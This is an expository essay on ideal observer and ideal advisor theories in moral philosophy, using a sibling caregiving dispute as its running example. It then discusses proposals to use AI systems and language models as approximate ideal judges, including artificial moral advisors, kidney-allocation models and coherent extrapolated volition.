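# Ideal observer and ideal advisor theories, and language models as approximate ideal judges

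## What do ideal observer and ideal advisor theories claim?

Ideal observer and ideal advisor theories are philosophical accounts of what makes a moral or evaluative judgement true. In an ideal observer theory, an act is right if it would win the approval of an imagined judge who knows the facts, pictures them vividly and takes nobody's side. In an ideal advisor theory, what is good for a person depends on what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Ideal observer theory goes back to eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, and twentieth-century philosophers gave both theories their present form. Language models, which learn to write from vast quantities of human text, have given practical form to the old question of whether anything real comes close to such a judge.

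Suppose Ruth and Martin's mother is eighty-three, lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring. Ruth has been offered a job in a city five hours away. Martin, who lives round the corner from their mother, thinks it would be wrong of Ruth to go and leave the care to him. Ruth thinks it would be permissible. They also disagree about whether the job would be good for Ruth. Martin suspects that his sister is in love with the idea of a new city and will be miserable there by the first winter, so the job would be bad for her, whatever its effect on anyone else.

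An ideal observer would settle the moral question. This imagined judge is the same for everyone, knows how fast the mother's health will fail and what Martin's evenings will be like, and is not a friend of either sibling. If this judge would disapprove of Ruth's going, Martin is right. The question about Ruth's own good calls for an ideal advisor, an improved and fully informed version of Ruth who knows how that first winter would go. If this advisor would want the actual Ruth to stay, the job is bad for the actual Ruth. Below, "ideal judge" refers to both figures, and "idealisation" refers to the changes (more information, more imagination, less bias) that turn an actual judge into an ideal one.

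### The spectators of Hume and Smith

David Hume noticed that people's feelings about a character vary with distance and self-interest, while their moral verdicts vary much less. We warm more to a friend's kindness than to a stranger's, but we call both kind. He explained that we correct our feelings by taking up a general point of view, in which we set our own interest aside and consider how someone's character affects the people who have dealings with them. To judge Ruth this way, Martin would have to set aside the fact that the burden falls on him and ask how her conduct would strike anyone who sympathised with those around her.

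Hume's spectator is an ordinary human being who has made some corrections, and philosophers dispute whether he counts as an ideal observer. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, quoted in Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), thinks an ideal observer would be the wrong standard for Hume's purpose, because people need a common standard to coordinate their judgements and nobody can anticipate how a being with unlimited knowledge would react.

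Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* traces how people come to imagine Adam Smith's impartial spectator. People judge one another's feelings by imagining themselves in the other's place, and they approve when the feeling they arrive at matches the one they observe. Because others judge them in the same way, they learn to see themselves from outside. They then discover that actual bystanders are often ignorant or have a stake in the matter. Since they want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they begin to imagine a bystander without those faults. From that standpoint, a person sees that he is "but one of the multitude" and weighs his own interests against another's as a third party with no connection to either would.

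Smith also observed that manners the Russians considered polite would have seemed rude at the French court, and he did not think either side was mistaken. This suggests that each society has its own spectator, which is a problem because a fair-minded slaveholder might be impartial only among slaveholders. Ben-Moshe answers with a two-stage reading of Smith. A societal spectator first corrects for misinformation and self-interest within a society's norms. A universal spectator then drops the society's limits on who counts as a person concerned, and so can condemn the norms themselves. Scholars still disagree about how far Smith meant to idealise the spectator. Klein, Swanson and Young (2025) look for a God-like grounding for its judgements, while a reply to them, *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator is Neither Divine nor an Ideal Observer*, presents it as the work of a fallible human imagination.

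### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth removed most human limits from the ideal observer. His *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951, though many later writers date it to 1952) analyses what ethical statements mean. In Ben-Moshe's summary, "x is right" means that any ideal observer would react to x in a certain way under certain conditions.

The word "would" makes the analysis dispositional, meaning that it concerns how an observer would react if one existed, whether or not one does. The analysis is also absolutist. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, explains that by "absolutist" Firth meant that ethical statements contain no hidden "I" or "my society" whose reference shifts with the speaker. If "it would be wrong to go" meant "I disapprove of going", Ruth and Martin could both be telling the truth about their own feelings, and they would not be disagreeing.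 On Firth's analysis they do disagree, because Martin affirms and Ruth denies the same claim about the same kind of observer. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this ground.

Firth gave his observer six attributes: he is omniscient about non-ethical facts, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

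**Omniscience** covers every non-ethical fact, even those that seem irrelevant to Ruth's decision, such as the weather on a distant planet. Firth included them all because he saw no way to pick out the relevant facts in advance, as he explains in a passage that Campbell quotes. Calling a fact relevant means that knowing it would change the ideal observer's reaction, so defining the observer as someone who knows the relevant facts would be circular.

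Richard Brandt, Firth's contemporary, suggested a way to define relevant facts without circularity. His proposal starts with an observer who has the other qualities but no beliefs, adds true beliefs, and counts a fact as relevant if vivid awareness of it changes the observer's reaction. Firth replied with the case of a man who is engaged to one woman and marries another. An observer who doesn't know about the engagement will react to news of the wedding as he would to any wedding, so a relevant fact will seem irrelevant. Campbell repairs the proposal by having the observer gain and lose beliefs in every possible order, and by counting a fact as relevant if losing the belief in it changes the reaction in at least one of these sequences. He imagines a husband whose gift of lilies makes his wife smile and laugh. Either fact alone leads the observer to favour the gift, so losing the belief about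 the smile changes nothing while the observer still knows about the laugh. In a sequence where the observer loses the belief about the laugh first, losing the belief about the smile does change the reaction. Nobody could carry out this procedure if there are infinitely many facts, but Campbell needs it only to show that relevance can be defined without circularity. In what follows, "full information" means knowledge of every non-moral fact that could bear on the judgement, including what the options would be like to live through.

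The list excludes moral facts for a similar reason. If the ideal observer knew whether it is wrong of Ruth to leave, "it is wrong" would mean that an observer who knows what is wrong would disapprove, which makes the definition circular. The observer has to reach a moral reaction using only nonmoral information. Requiring the observer to have good character raises a milder form of the same worry. Kawall considers a version of the theory with a virtuous observer and grants that it would need an independent account of the virtues.

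**Omnipercipience** is Firth's term for the power to imagine vividly, and all at once, everything one knows. Someone without it could know that Martin will be up at three in the morning twice a week but not picture it as if they were there. Firth appealed to moralists' observation that many crimes come from a lack of imagination, and that people might treat strangers like brothers if the strangers' joys and sorrows were as vivid to them. Campbell does not require this power. He finds that Firth's description mixes picturing an event with picturing what it is like for someone to undergo it, and only the second seems to him important for moral understanding. He also points out that a vindictive observer could use a strong imagination to work out how to hurt people.

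The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare ran into the same difficulty. He made vivid imagining central to moral reasoning. Michael Smith (2025) recounts in *The Ethics of Agency* that Hare thought people who imagined themselves in everyone's situation would come to favour the act that best satisfied everyone's preferences taken together. In his early work, though, Hare admitted that some people could do this and still prefer something else, or have no such general preference. A judge therefore needs something more than imagination to arrive at approval or disapproval.

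The observer is **disinterested** in that he has no interest in any particular person or thing as such. He may care that frail old people are safe, but he may not care more about one of them because she is his mother. Roughly, an interest passes Firth's test if one can describe its object without a proper name or a word such as "my". The observer is **dispassionate** in that his emotions pass the same test. Martin's old grudge against his sister would disqualify him, and so would jealousy or personal loyalty, because each is directed at a particular individual. The observer may still have emotions that are not directed at particular individuals. He is **consistent** in that he reacts to Ruth's going in exactly the same way each time he considers it.

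The last attribute, that he is **otherwise normal**, is needed because a being could know everything, have no favourites and never waver, and still have no reaction to Ruth's case, or one that no human being would recognise as moral. Ordinary human psychology has to supply the approvals and disapprovals. Firth conceded that any plausible description of such an observer would be "a partial description of God", and critics have asked why the verdicts of such a figure should have any authority over people.

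Firth deliberately leaves love and compassion off the list. He thinks knowledge and disinterestedness already provide whatever these contribute to judgement, so having them does not make a man a better judge, though it may make him a better person. Campbell disagrees and makes benevolence, an impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures, the observer's central trait. He adds proper information and rationality and keeps the rest of the psychology as simple as possible. Campbell says his observer has almost nothing in common with Firth's. Two philosophers who appeal to "the ideal observer" in Ruth's case can therefore have quite different judges in mind.

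Brandt gave the theory a more approachable form in *Ethical Theory* (1959). On his version, "x is better than y" means that anyone who was fully informed and vividly imaginative about x and y, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer x to y. The judge can be anyone who meets these conditions, and needs to be informed only about the options being compared. Brandt requires a calm frame of mind instead of Firth's stricter freedom from personal emotion, and he omits consistency. He also specifies the reaction as a preference, which ranks Ruth's going against her staying, whereas Firth's formula judges a single act. Firth wanted to explain what moral words mean, but Brandt, as Ben-Moshe notes, used the idea mainly as a standard for telling correct moral judgements from incorrect ones.

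### Ideal advisors

Whether the job would be good for Ruth is a question about one person, and an impartial stranger is not obviously the best judge of it. Her present wishes are not a safe guide either. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the examples of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who doesn't want pineapple only because he has never tasted it. Philosophers who want a person's good to depend on her own desires have therefore looked to the desires she would have if she were fully informed. Sobel traces this approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two things is the one that people fully acquainted with both would prefer, moral considerations aside. Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Hare, Brandt and Peter Railton among those who have since endorsed or developed it.

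The standard version is Railton's, from *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. He then asks what A+ would want his ordinary self to want if he were to find himself in A's actual position. What A+ wants for himself would not help A. For instance, A+ doesn't want more information, because he has all there is, but he may well want the less informed A to look for some.

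In one example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids, but would still want him to drink them. So clear liquids, not milk, are good for Lonnie. Similarly, Ruth-Plus would know whether the first winter in the new city is a brief bad period or the start of years of loneliness, and would want Ruth's desires to reflect that.

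This procedure does not make the advisor impartial. Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that something repellent is part of their good, and he would rather call such ends morally bad than deny that they are good for those people. The siblings' two questions can therefore have different answers. If Ruth-Plus wanted Ruth to take the job but every ideal observer disapproved of her taking it, the job would be good for Ruth but wrong for her to take.

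David Lewis and Michael Smith extended the method beyond a person's own good. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) discuss theories that explain value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude under suitable conditions. Smith's contribution concerns rightness, and Lewis's concerns value in general. For Lewis, the suitable condition was full imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. According to Sobel, Lewis reasoned that people who are unsure whether something is good for them already try to imagine it more fully, and trust their resulting desires more.

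In his later work, Michael Smith applies the method to reasons for action. Each person has an ideal counterpart whose abilities to learn what the world is like and to satisfy desires are as great and secure as possible. The counterpart has plans for every contingency, including being the actual, limited person, and the actual person has reason to do whatever the counterpart plans for her circumstances. Smith then argues that the need for secure abilities limits what these counterparts can desire. If an agent's knowledge depended on other people happening not to want to deceive her, she would have it only by luck. For the abilities to be secure, all ideal agents must want every agent to have them and must want not to interfere with their use. If he is right, every ideal advisor has some moral concern, even though the definition of an ideal advisor doesn't include impartiality.

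| Theory | Whose ideal | Impartial? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer (Firth, Brandt) | An imagined judge, the same for everyone | Yes, by definition | Morality |
| Ideal advisor (Railton) | An improved version of one particular person | No | That person's good |
| Ideal advisor (Lewis) | Ourselves, with full imaginative acquaintance | Not required | Value in general |
| Ideal advisor (Michael Smith) | Each agent's ideal counterpart | Not by definition, though some shared concern follows if his argument works | Reasons for action, moral ones included |

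### Constituting a truth and tracking one

Most of these theories are forms of response-dependence, the view that a moral fact consists in how some judge would respond. Campbell writes the general pattern as a schema with blanks: x is morally valuable if and only if, and because, x elicits response R from subject S. Sweetness is a familiar parallel, since for sugar to be sweet is for it to produce a certain taste in people under ordinary conditions. With an ideal judge in the place of S, actual people can be wrong. Martin may disapprove of Ruth's going, and the whole street with him, and all of them may be mistaken, because none of them is ideal. (Some philosophers, John McDowell among them, would say that a valuable thing merits the response, where the schema has it merely elicit one. Campbell thinks that talk of merit does little work once the right observer is in place.)

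The word "because" in the schema separates the view that an ideal observer's reactions constitute moral truths from the view that they only track them. A jury's guilty verdict illustrates both relations. It makes it true that the defendant stands convicted, and, if the jury is a good one, it also indicates that he did what the prosecution said, without making that true. An ideal observer theory in the strict sense claims that the observer's reactions constitute moral truths. Kawall is explicit that acts are right because ideal observers would take a favourable attitude to them, and that these observers do more than skilfully detect a rightness that was already there. A philosopher who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's reactions can still value an informed and impartial judge as the best available means of finding out what those facts are.

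Railton's advisor tracks a person's good, although the theory at first seems to say that the advisor constitutes it. Railton writes in effect that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make it true that he needs clear liquids, and that Lonnie-Plus would reason from those facts. Lonnie-Plus's wishes follow from Lonnie's interest rather than creating it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, reads the account the same way and doubts that it can achieve everything Railton wants from it. Sobel, by contrast, thinks subjectivists are committed to the claim that the relevant desires ground a person's good. Some critics, especially David Enoch, doubt that anyone who accepts this claim has a reason to idealise the desires.

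If a judge's response only tracks the truth, another instrument might track it as well or better, however it works internally. But if the response constitutes the truth, an imperfect stand-in can be right only by agreeing with that judge.

### Language models, and two ways to approximate a judge

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Its developers feed it text from websites, books, articles and computer code, divided into words and parts of words, and have it predict what comes next at each point. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. If it is given the opening of a letter to an advice column about a sister who wants to move away, it continues with the kind of text found in such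 columns, and if it is given the start of a furious post on the same subject, it continues furiously. Its training rewards accurate prediction in both cases and does not favour the columnist's view over the angry poster's.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers write or collect examples of good answers and train the model to produce similar ones. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. Some developers also write down principles and have a model grade answers against them. The result is a persona, the character or standpoint from which the model answers. In commercial assistants, it is usually helpful, even-tempered and slow to take sides. A user can change the persona with a prompt, asking the same model to write as Martin's oldest friend or as an impartial judge.

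Suppose Ruth and Martin put their quarrel to such a model. It could approximate an ideal judge in two ways. It could resemble one, by knowing the facts that bear on the case, understanding what each sibling's life would be like, having no stake in the outcome, and responding to all this with its own approval or disapproval. Or it could accurately predict what an informed and impartial judge would say about Ruth, which it might do while having few of that judge's qualities and perhaps no reactions at all.

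Kawall relies on the same distinction to defend ideal observer theories. Several critics had objected that finite people cannot take up the standpoint of an omniscient observer, and so can never know what is right. Kawall answers that people need only predict the observer's reactions, just as someone with good methods can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation. He adds, quoting Cynthia Stark, that Firth never advised anyone to imitate the ideal observer when deciding what to do. People can use whatever works, including conversation with others who notice their biases and the example of admirable people. One of his examples is Dorothy Day, who helped found the Catholic Worker movement and its houses for the homeless. She was well informed about poverty and gave no sign of thinking that remote astronomical facts bore on it, which is some reason to expect that a virtuous ideal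 observer would not think so either.

Being an ideal observer and predicting one's verdicts require different things of a language model. A model with all six of Firth's attributes would be an ideal observer, and on his analysis its reaction would have to agree with that of every other ideal observer. But the sixth attribute is a normal human psychology, and it is far from clear that a language model could have one. A model that only predicts the verdicts doesn't need a human psychology, but it can be trusted only as far as its record of getting such verdicts right, and nobody has an ideal observer to check it against. When the question is what is good for Ruth, a language model can only predict. Ruth-Plus is Ruth with the same tastes and history but much more knowledge, and a language model cannot be that person. At most, it can use what Ruth has told it about herself to predict what Ruth-Plus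 would want.

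## Who has proposed a machine as an approximate ideal judge, and how would it work?

Years before any language model could discuss Ruth's case, philosophers and AI researchers designed machines that would judge, or help people judge, somewhat as an ideal judge would. The designs differ most in whose values they start from. Their starting points range from the principles of a single user to the wishes of everyone alive. Language models have added another possible starting point, the written record of what people have thought about how to live.

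### One user's principles

People often fall short of their own moral standards. Someone who cares about the environment may drop a cup in the wrong bin because she can't tell what it's made of or where the bin's contents go. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose an artificial moral advisor, a computer system that would take her principles as given and tell her which of her options fits them best.

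They model it on a restaurant app. A person who wants somewhere close, cheap and reasonably good enters those criteria on her phone. The software takes in information about the city, turns it into a map of what matters for her purpose, searches for restaurants that meet the criteria, and displays them. She might also care about animals and want a place that serves only vegetarian food or only meat from non-intensive farms. The software then follows the same four steps, treating this moral criterion like the others. Without the app she would probably choose worse, because a restaurant's name, the colour of its sign and the wording of its menu sway people even when they believe they are choosing on health or ethical grounds.

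Few people could type in a moral theory, so the advisor would ask the user what she considers appropriate in various situations, store her answers and infer rules from them. It could rank her options as well as name the best one, and it could consider a partner's values when a choice affects both of them. A strict utilitarian's advisor would use only expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Other users' advisors would balance expected utility against other considerations, such as religious duties.

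If Ruth believes that brothers and sisters owe a parent equal shares of care, her advisor might tell her to stay. If Martin believed that nobody has to give up a career for a parent, which he doesn't, his advisor would tell him that Ruth may go. The two answers would not contradict each other, because each means "if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do". Giubilini and Savulescu accept that their advisor is therefore not absolute in Firth's sense. They think ethical relativism is indefensible as a philosophical position, but they want the advisor to respect its user's autonomy, and they regard a relativistic advisor as a practical first step.

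The advisor isn't omniscient either. A working machine has to leave out most facts, and this one uses the user's values to determine which are relevant. This isn't circular in the way Firth feared, because the advisor isn't meant to define rightness. Like an omnipercipient observer, it uses many facts at once, but none of its four steps involves picturing Martin's nights. It is disinterested unless the user tells it to favour someone, and it is consistent because the same criteria and facts produce the same advice. Giubilini and Savulescu call it dispassionate "exactly like Firth's ideal observer", but Firth only ruled out emotions directed at particular individuals, while their advisor has no emotions at all.

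The remaining requirement is that the observer be otherwise normal. The advisor is not a person, but Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the user and the advisor together would be normal in every respect that the user hasn't handed over. This matters because an ideal observer theory needs the observer to react, and the advisor has no reactions. They concede that if judging something right means feeling approval of it, as Hume thought, the machine cannot replace that feeling. The approval has to come from the user, who gives the advisor its principles and decides whether to accept its advice. She can also learn from advice she can't accept. A utilitarian told that she ought to give half her income to charity might settle on a third, or decide that utilitarianism asks too much of people. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements reflective equilibrium.

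Jonathan Harrison complained in 1956 that "nothing answers to the description of an ideal observer" that Firth gave. Critics asked what use the theory is to human beings if none of them can be such an observer. Kawall replied that people need only predict the observer. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that a machine could bring people closer to the observer's condition than they can get unaided. This only partly answers Harrison, because their machine lacks two of the features that made Firth's observer ideal, omniscience and independence from anyone's principles. The machine would also efficiently serve a user with vicious principles. To prevent this, they would have moral experts install filters, for example against advising anyone to kill or steal. These filters are moral judgements that come from neither the user nor an ideal observer, and Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the filters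 would make the advisor unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified.

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) adapt the proposal to language models in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*. They suggest training a personal model on a user's writing and other information about her, so that it can infer her values and detect when they shift. Such a model might predict Ruth's wishes quite well. But her old emails show what she valued when she wrote them, not what she would have valued if she had known what Ruth-Plus knows.

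### The choices of people in surveys

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a machine that predicts what a transplant surgeon would decide if he were informed, clear-headed and unbiased. They describe a case they heard from a surgeon. A phone call wakes a transplant surgeon at three in the morning. A donor has died in a car crash, and he has a few minutes to decide which of his patients will get the kidney. He is groggy, has no time to read the charts, and presumably likes some of the patients more than others.

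Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea partly from Thurgood Marshall, a United States Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this claim in 1976 and, according to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, confirmed it. If researchers can find out what the public would think about executions if it were better informed, perhaps they can do the same for kidney allocation.

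They begin by asking members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They merge duplicate answers, clarify vague ones, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the edited list with new participants. In early surveys, almost everyone wanted urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success to count. The vast majority wanted race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth not to count. People disagreed about mental health, criminal records and the number of dependants.

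Participants then choose between pairs of imaginary patients. One patient might have waited longer, while the other is younger and has two children. A participant may also flip a coin, which helps show what differences she considers too small to matter. The researchers infer from these choices how much each feature counts, because people are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much weight each should have. A machine learning program fits a model to one set of choices and tests it on another. The model has to allow for interactions between features. For example, many people count having children in a patient's favour, but may give it little or no weight if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

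So far the model predicts what people say, including their mistakes. To correct for ignorance, researchers give participants different amounts of information and see whether their choices change. Suppose a participant passes over a heavy drinker but chooses him once she learns that drinking did not cause his disease. If she thinks the cause is relevant, she has reason to prefer her second choice, and the corrected model should predict that one. To correct for confusion, researchers vary the number of features they list for each patient, using perhaps three, six or nine. If age dominates a participant's choices only when there are nine features, she may be relying on it because she has lost track of the rest. But age may also matter more to her in that context, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

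To correct for bias, the researchers hide the features that participants have ruled out. Hiding race is not enough if a postcode reveals it, so they also compare how often black and white patients get the kidney when their other features are equal, and adjust for any difference. They need to know the patients' race to make this comparison, even though the model must not use it to choose.

The surgeon gets a forecast of his own improved judgement from a model trained on his choices in hundreds of such conflicts. He still makes the decision, but he can be more confident if the forecast matches his view, and he has a reason to stop and perhaps call someone if it doesn't. The same method could combine the models of many individuals into one for a hospital or a country, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call "artificial improved democracy".

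Unlike Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, this machine predicts an ideal judge's verdict directly. Its designers need an ideal observer's disapproval only as evidence that an act is wrong, and do not claim that it constitutes wrongness. Their observer has to be informed, rational and impartial, a shorter list than Firth's. Human psychology enters through the survey participants. The designers have not tried all of the corrections, and the method can remove only the errors that somebody has thought to test for. It also relies on participants to say what counts as a bias. In a town where most people thought that religion should decide who gets a kidney, religion would go on the list of relevant features. Researchers could remove it on other grounds, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg allow, but they would then impose a standard that the participants reject. Smith's spectator has the same problem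 in the fair-minded slaveholder's society.

### The wishes of humankind

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes a far more powerful machine. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI so much more capable than people that its goal would shape their whole future. He distrusted any list of moral principles that programmers wrote, because the programmers could be wrong and might not get a second chance. He wanted the machine to work out what people would want under better conditions, and to begin from that.

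Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. To find a volition, the machine needs a model of Fred's mind and a definite procedure for changing that model. In the discussion under *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, a commenter who refers to himself as Eliezer outlines such a procedure. The AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts his decisions. It separates what he values from what he believes, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If a man reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the model of him will choose the water in the second run.

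Better beliefs are only Yudkowsky's first condition. He asks what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. *Thinking faster* includes thinking better. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought they would prefer a neater method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

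The wish to be a better person is harder to apply. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. The machine examines its model of Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. It also finds that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this wish would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred strongly wants it now.

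The condition about company is there because people form their views by living and arguing with others. A model of each person thinking alone would leave out this influence, along with whatever makes people kinder to one another.

Under the remaining conditions, the machine should leave options open where the future depends on choices that humanity has not yet made. Where people's wishes conflict, it should consider their strength and clarity as well as their number, so that a mild, muddled preference in 60% of humanity might not prevail against a strong and clear one in 10%. If Fred would not want a certain desire to count towards his volition, the machine should not count it. If people would want a different procedure altogether, the machine should adopt that one.

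Yudkowsky gives three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in someone who would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the actual person. It is short if Ruth would turn down the job as soon as she heard how the first winter would go, and long if she would turn it down only after decades of reflection, for reasons that mean nothing to her now. All three should weaken a positive instruction more than a warning. Suppose people's remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but a fair reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If the result is too chaotic to read, the machine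 should leave the problem to its programmers or shut down rather than guess.

He gives much less latitude to people who claim to know what someone else really wants, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere. If Ruth has heard what Martin thinks about the winter and still disagrees, her disagreement is final, and Martin can't claim to speak for her true wishes.

Of the judges described so far, Railton's advisor is the most like Yudkowsky's procedure. Both start with actual people and improve them, but Lonnie-Plus advises one man, while Yudkowsky's procedure combines everyone's improved wishes into a single set. The people in the model keep their loves and loyalties unless they would disown them on reflection, so none of them has to be disinterested or dispassionate. The procedure is impartial because it gives the programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's.

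Another commenter in the same thread calls ideal advisor theories "metaphysical", because they are attempts to define what goodness is, and the extrapolation procedure "epistemic", because it is meant to find a workable approximation to the good. Yudkowsky's view is closer to the metaphysical side than this suggests, since he writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give under his conditions "and call it the right answer".

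Yudkowsky also wrote in the essay that it was already obsolete. Within two days he had come to see the procedure less as a description of a good future than as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking humanity what it wants, and the answer might be something else entirely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later, plainer version, in which the machine should do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and knew and controlled themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Yudkowsky acknowledged that all this might be technically impossible.

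| Firth's attribute | Artificial moral advisor | Model of kidney choices | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | No: the user's values limit which facts it gathers | No: informed about the choice at hand | As far as the machine's own knowledge goes |
| Omnipercipient | Uses many facts at once, without imagining them | No: freedom from confusion takes its place | Not required, though people think faster and better |
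| Disinterested | Yes, unless the user instructs otherwise | Yes, by the participants' own idea of bias | No: everyone's own interests go in |
| Dispassionate | Yes, with no emotions at all | Corrects only for distorting emotions | No |
| Consistent | Yes, given the same criteria and facts | Corrects for the order and wording of questions | Muddled wishes count for less |
| Otherwise normal | Only together with its user | Through the people surveyed | Through humankind |

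### What people have written

Before they settled on surveys, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg considered a design much closer to a language model. Perhaps a thousand participants would each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words and mark which acts were wrong, and a neural network would learn to predict the verdicts from the wording. They rejected this design because it would need an enormous amount of data and could not explain its verdicts in terms that people would recognise as reasons. Developers of language models have since found the data. The models can also give reasons for their verdicts, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdicts.

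Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, discusses machine learning in general, but his argument suits language models well. The spectator that Smith asks people to imagine can know no more than they do and shares their society's prejudices. They have no clear method for consulting it and no way to tell in advance whether its verdict is justified. A machine that has learnt from far more varied circumstances than one person could meet might be less parochial, and people can question it directly. They could use its answers as hints about how their conduct looks to others.

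Tomczak acknowledges that a machine that has learnt only from one society would amplify that society's prejudices, and that if the inner and outer spectators disagree, people still can't tell which is right. He also notes that Smith's spectator judges by sympathy, which requires an understanding of emotion that he found missing in the models of his day. As an alternative, he proposes a main AI that makes decisions but has to consult a set of moral agents inside itself, each responsible for one kind of ethical problem. He doesn't explain how to make those agents good judges of their problems.

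Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* describes a judge that a language model resembles more closely. Hume thought that beauty is a sentiment in the person who perceives it, but that some people's sentiments are a better guide than others'. His true critics have good sense, notice fine details, have long practice, have compared many works, and are free from prejudice. A language model has been trained on more poems than any critic has read, registers small differences in wording, and has no personal ties to the poets. But as far as anyone knows, it has no sentiments about the poems. A defender could answer that it has learnt from the sentiments of others, since its training text records which poems people quoted, praised and kept in print for centuries. The model would then be predicting the true critics' verdict without being a true critic itself. But the same text also contains the judgments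 of many bad critics, so the defender needs a way to pick out the good ones. Hume's readers have long suspected that his account is circular on this point, because it identifies good critics by the works they admire and good works by the critics who admire them.

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026), which is still a draft, makes the fullest case for language models in particular. Neuman starts from John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion. Critics object that nobody can really do this, since a rich man who pretends not to know that he is rich still has a rich man's experience. A language model has no personal history or financial interests to set aside, but it has learnt from what very many kinds of people wrote about theirs. Neuman thinks a model might therefore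 reach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than by removing them, as Rawls proposed. He calls the result a "view from everywhere", in contrast to Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere", a wholly detached standpoint.

In Neuman's procedure, someone asks a model a moral question without assigning the model an identity, and treats its default answer as the product of all the standpoints in its training. His case depends most on one of Firth's attributes, disinterestedness. He does not claim that the model is omniscient, and he grants that it has never been hungry or humiliated.

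He also grants that an answer can sound impartial for several reasons. Suppose a model says that Ruth may take the job if she pays for some of the care and comes home every month. Neuman's four explanations would apply to this answer as follows:

- **Genuine abstraction.** The model disregards who the siblings are and attends to their basic liberties and to whoever is worst off. It would say the same if Martin had the job offer.
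- **Corpus averaging.** The model splits the difference between writers who would have told Ruth to stay and writers who would have told her to go.
- **Dominant discourse.** The model repeats the outlook of educated, English-speaking professionals, who may think it normal to move for work and to pay for care.
- **Post-training.** Developers have rewarded the model for answers that sound fair and inclusive and avoid harm, and a compromise sounds like that.

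Only genuine abstraction would make the model impartial in anything like Firth's sense. An average of what people have written is no more impartial than the selection of writers, and Neuman stresses that the rich and well connected write and preserve far more than others do. Anyone who tries to correct this imbalance must decide whether to weight voices by number, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, which is itself a question of justice. Neuman suggests distinguishing between the explanations by varying the identities in a case and by comparing base models with post-trained ones. In his abstract he announces data from such a comparison, along with human judgements, but the draft contains no results, so his thesis remains a hypothesis. He claims only an advisory role for the models, and adds that a model that acquires lasting goals could become another interested party.

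### The argument in outline

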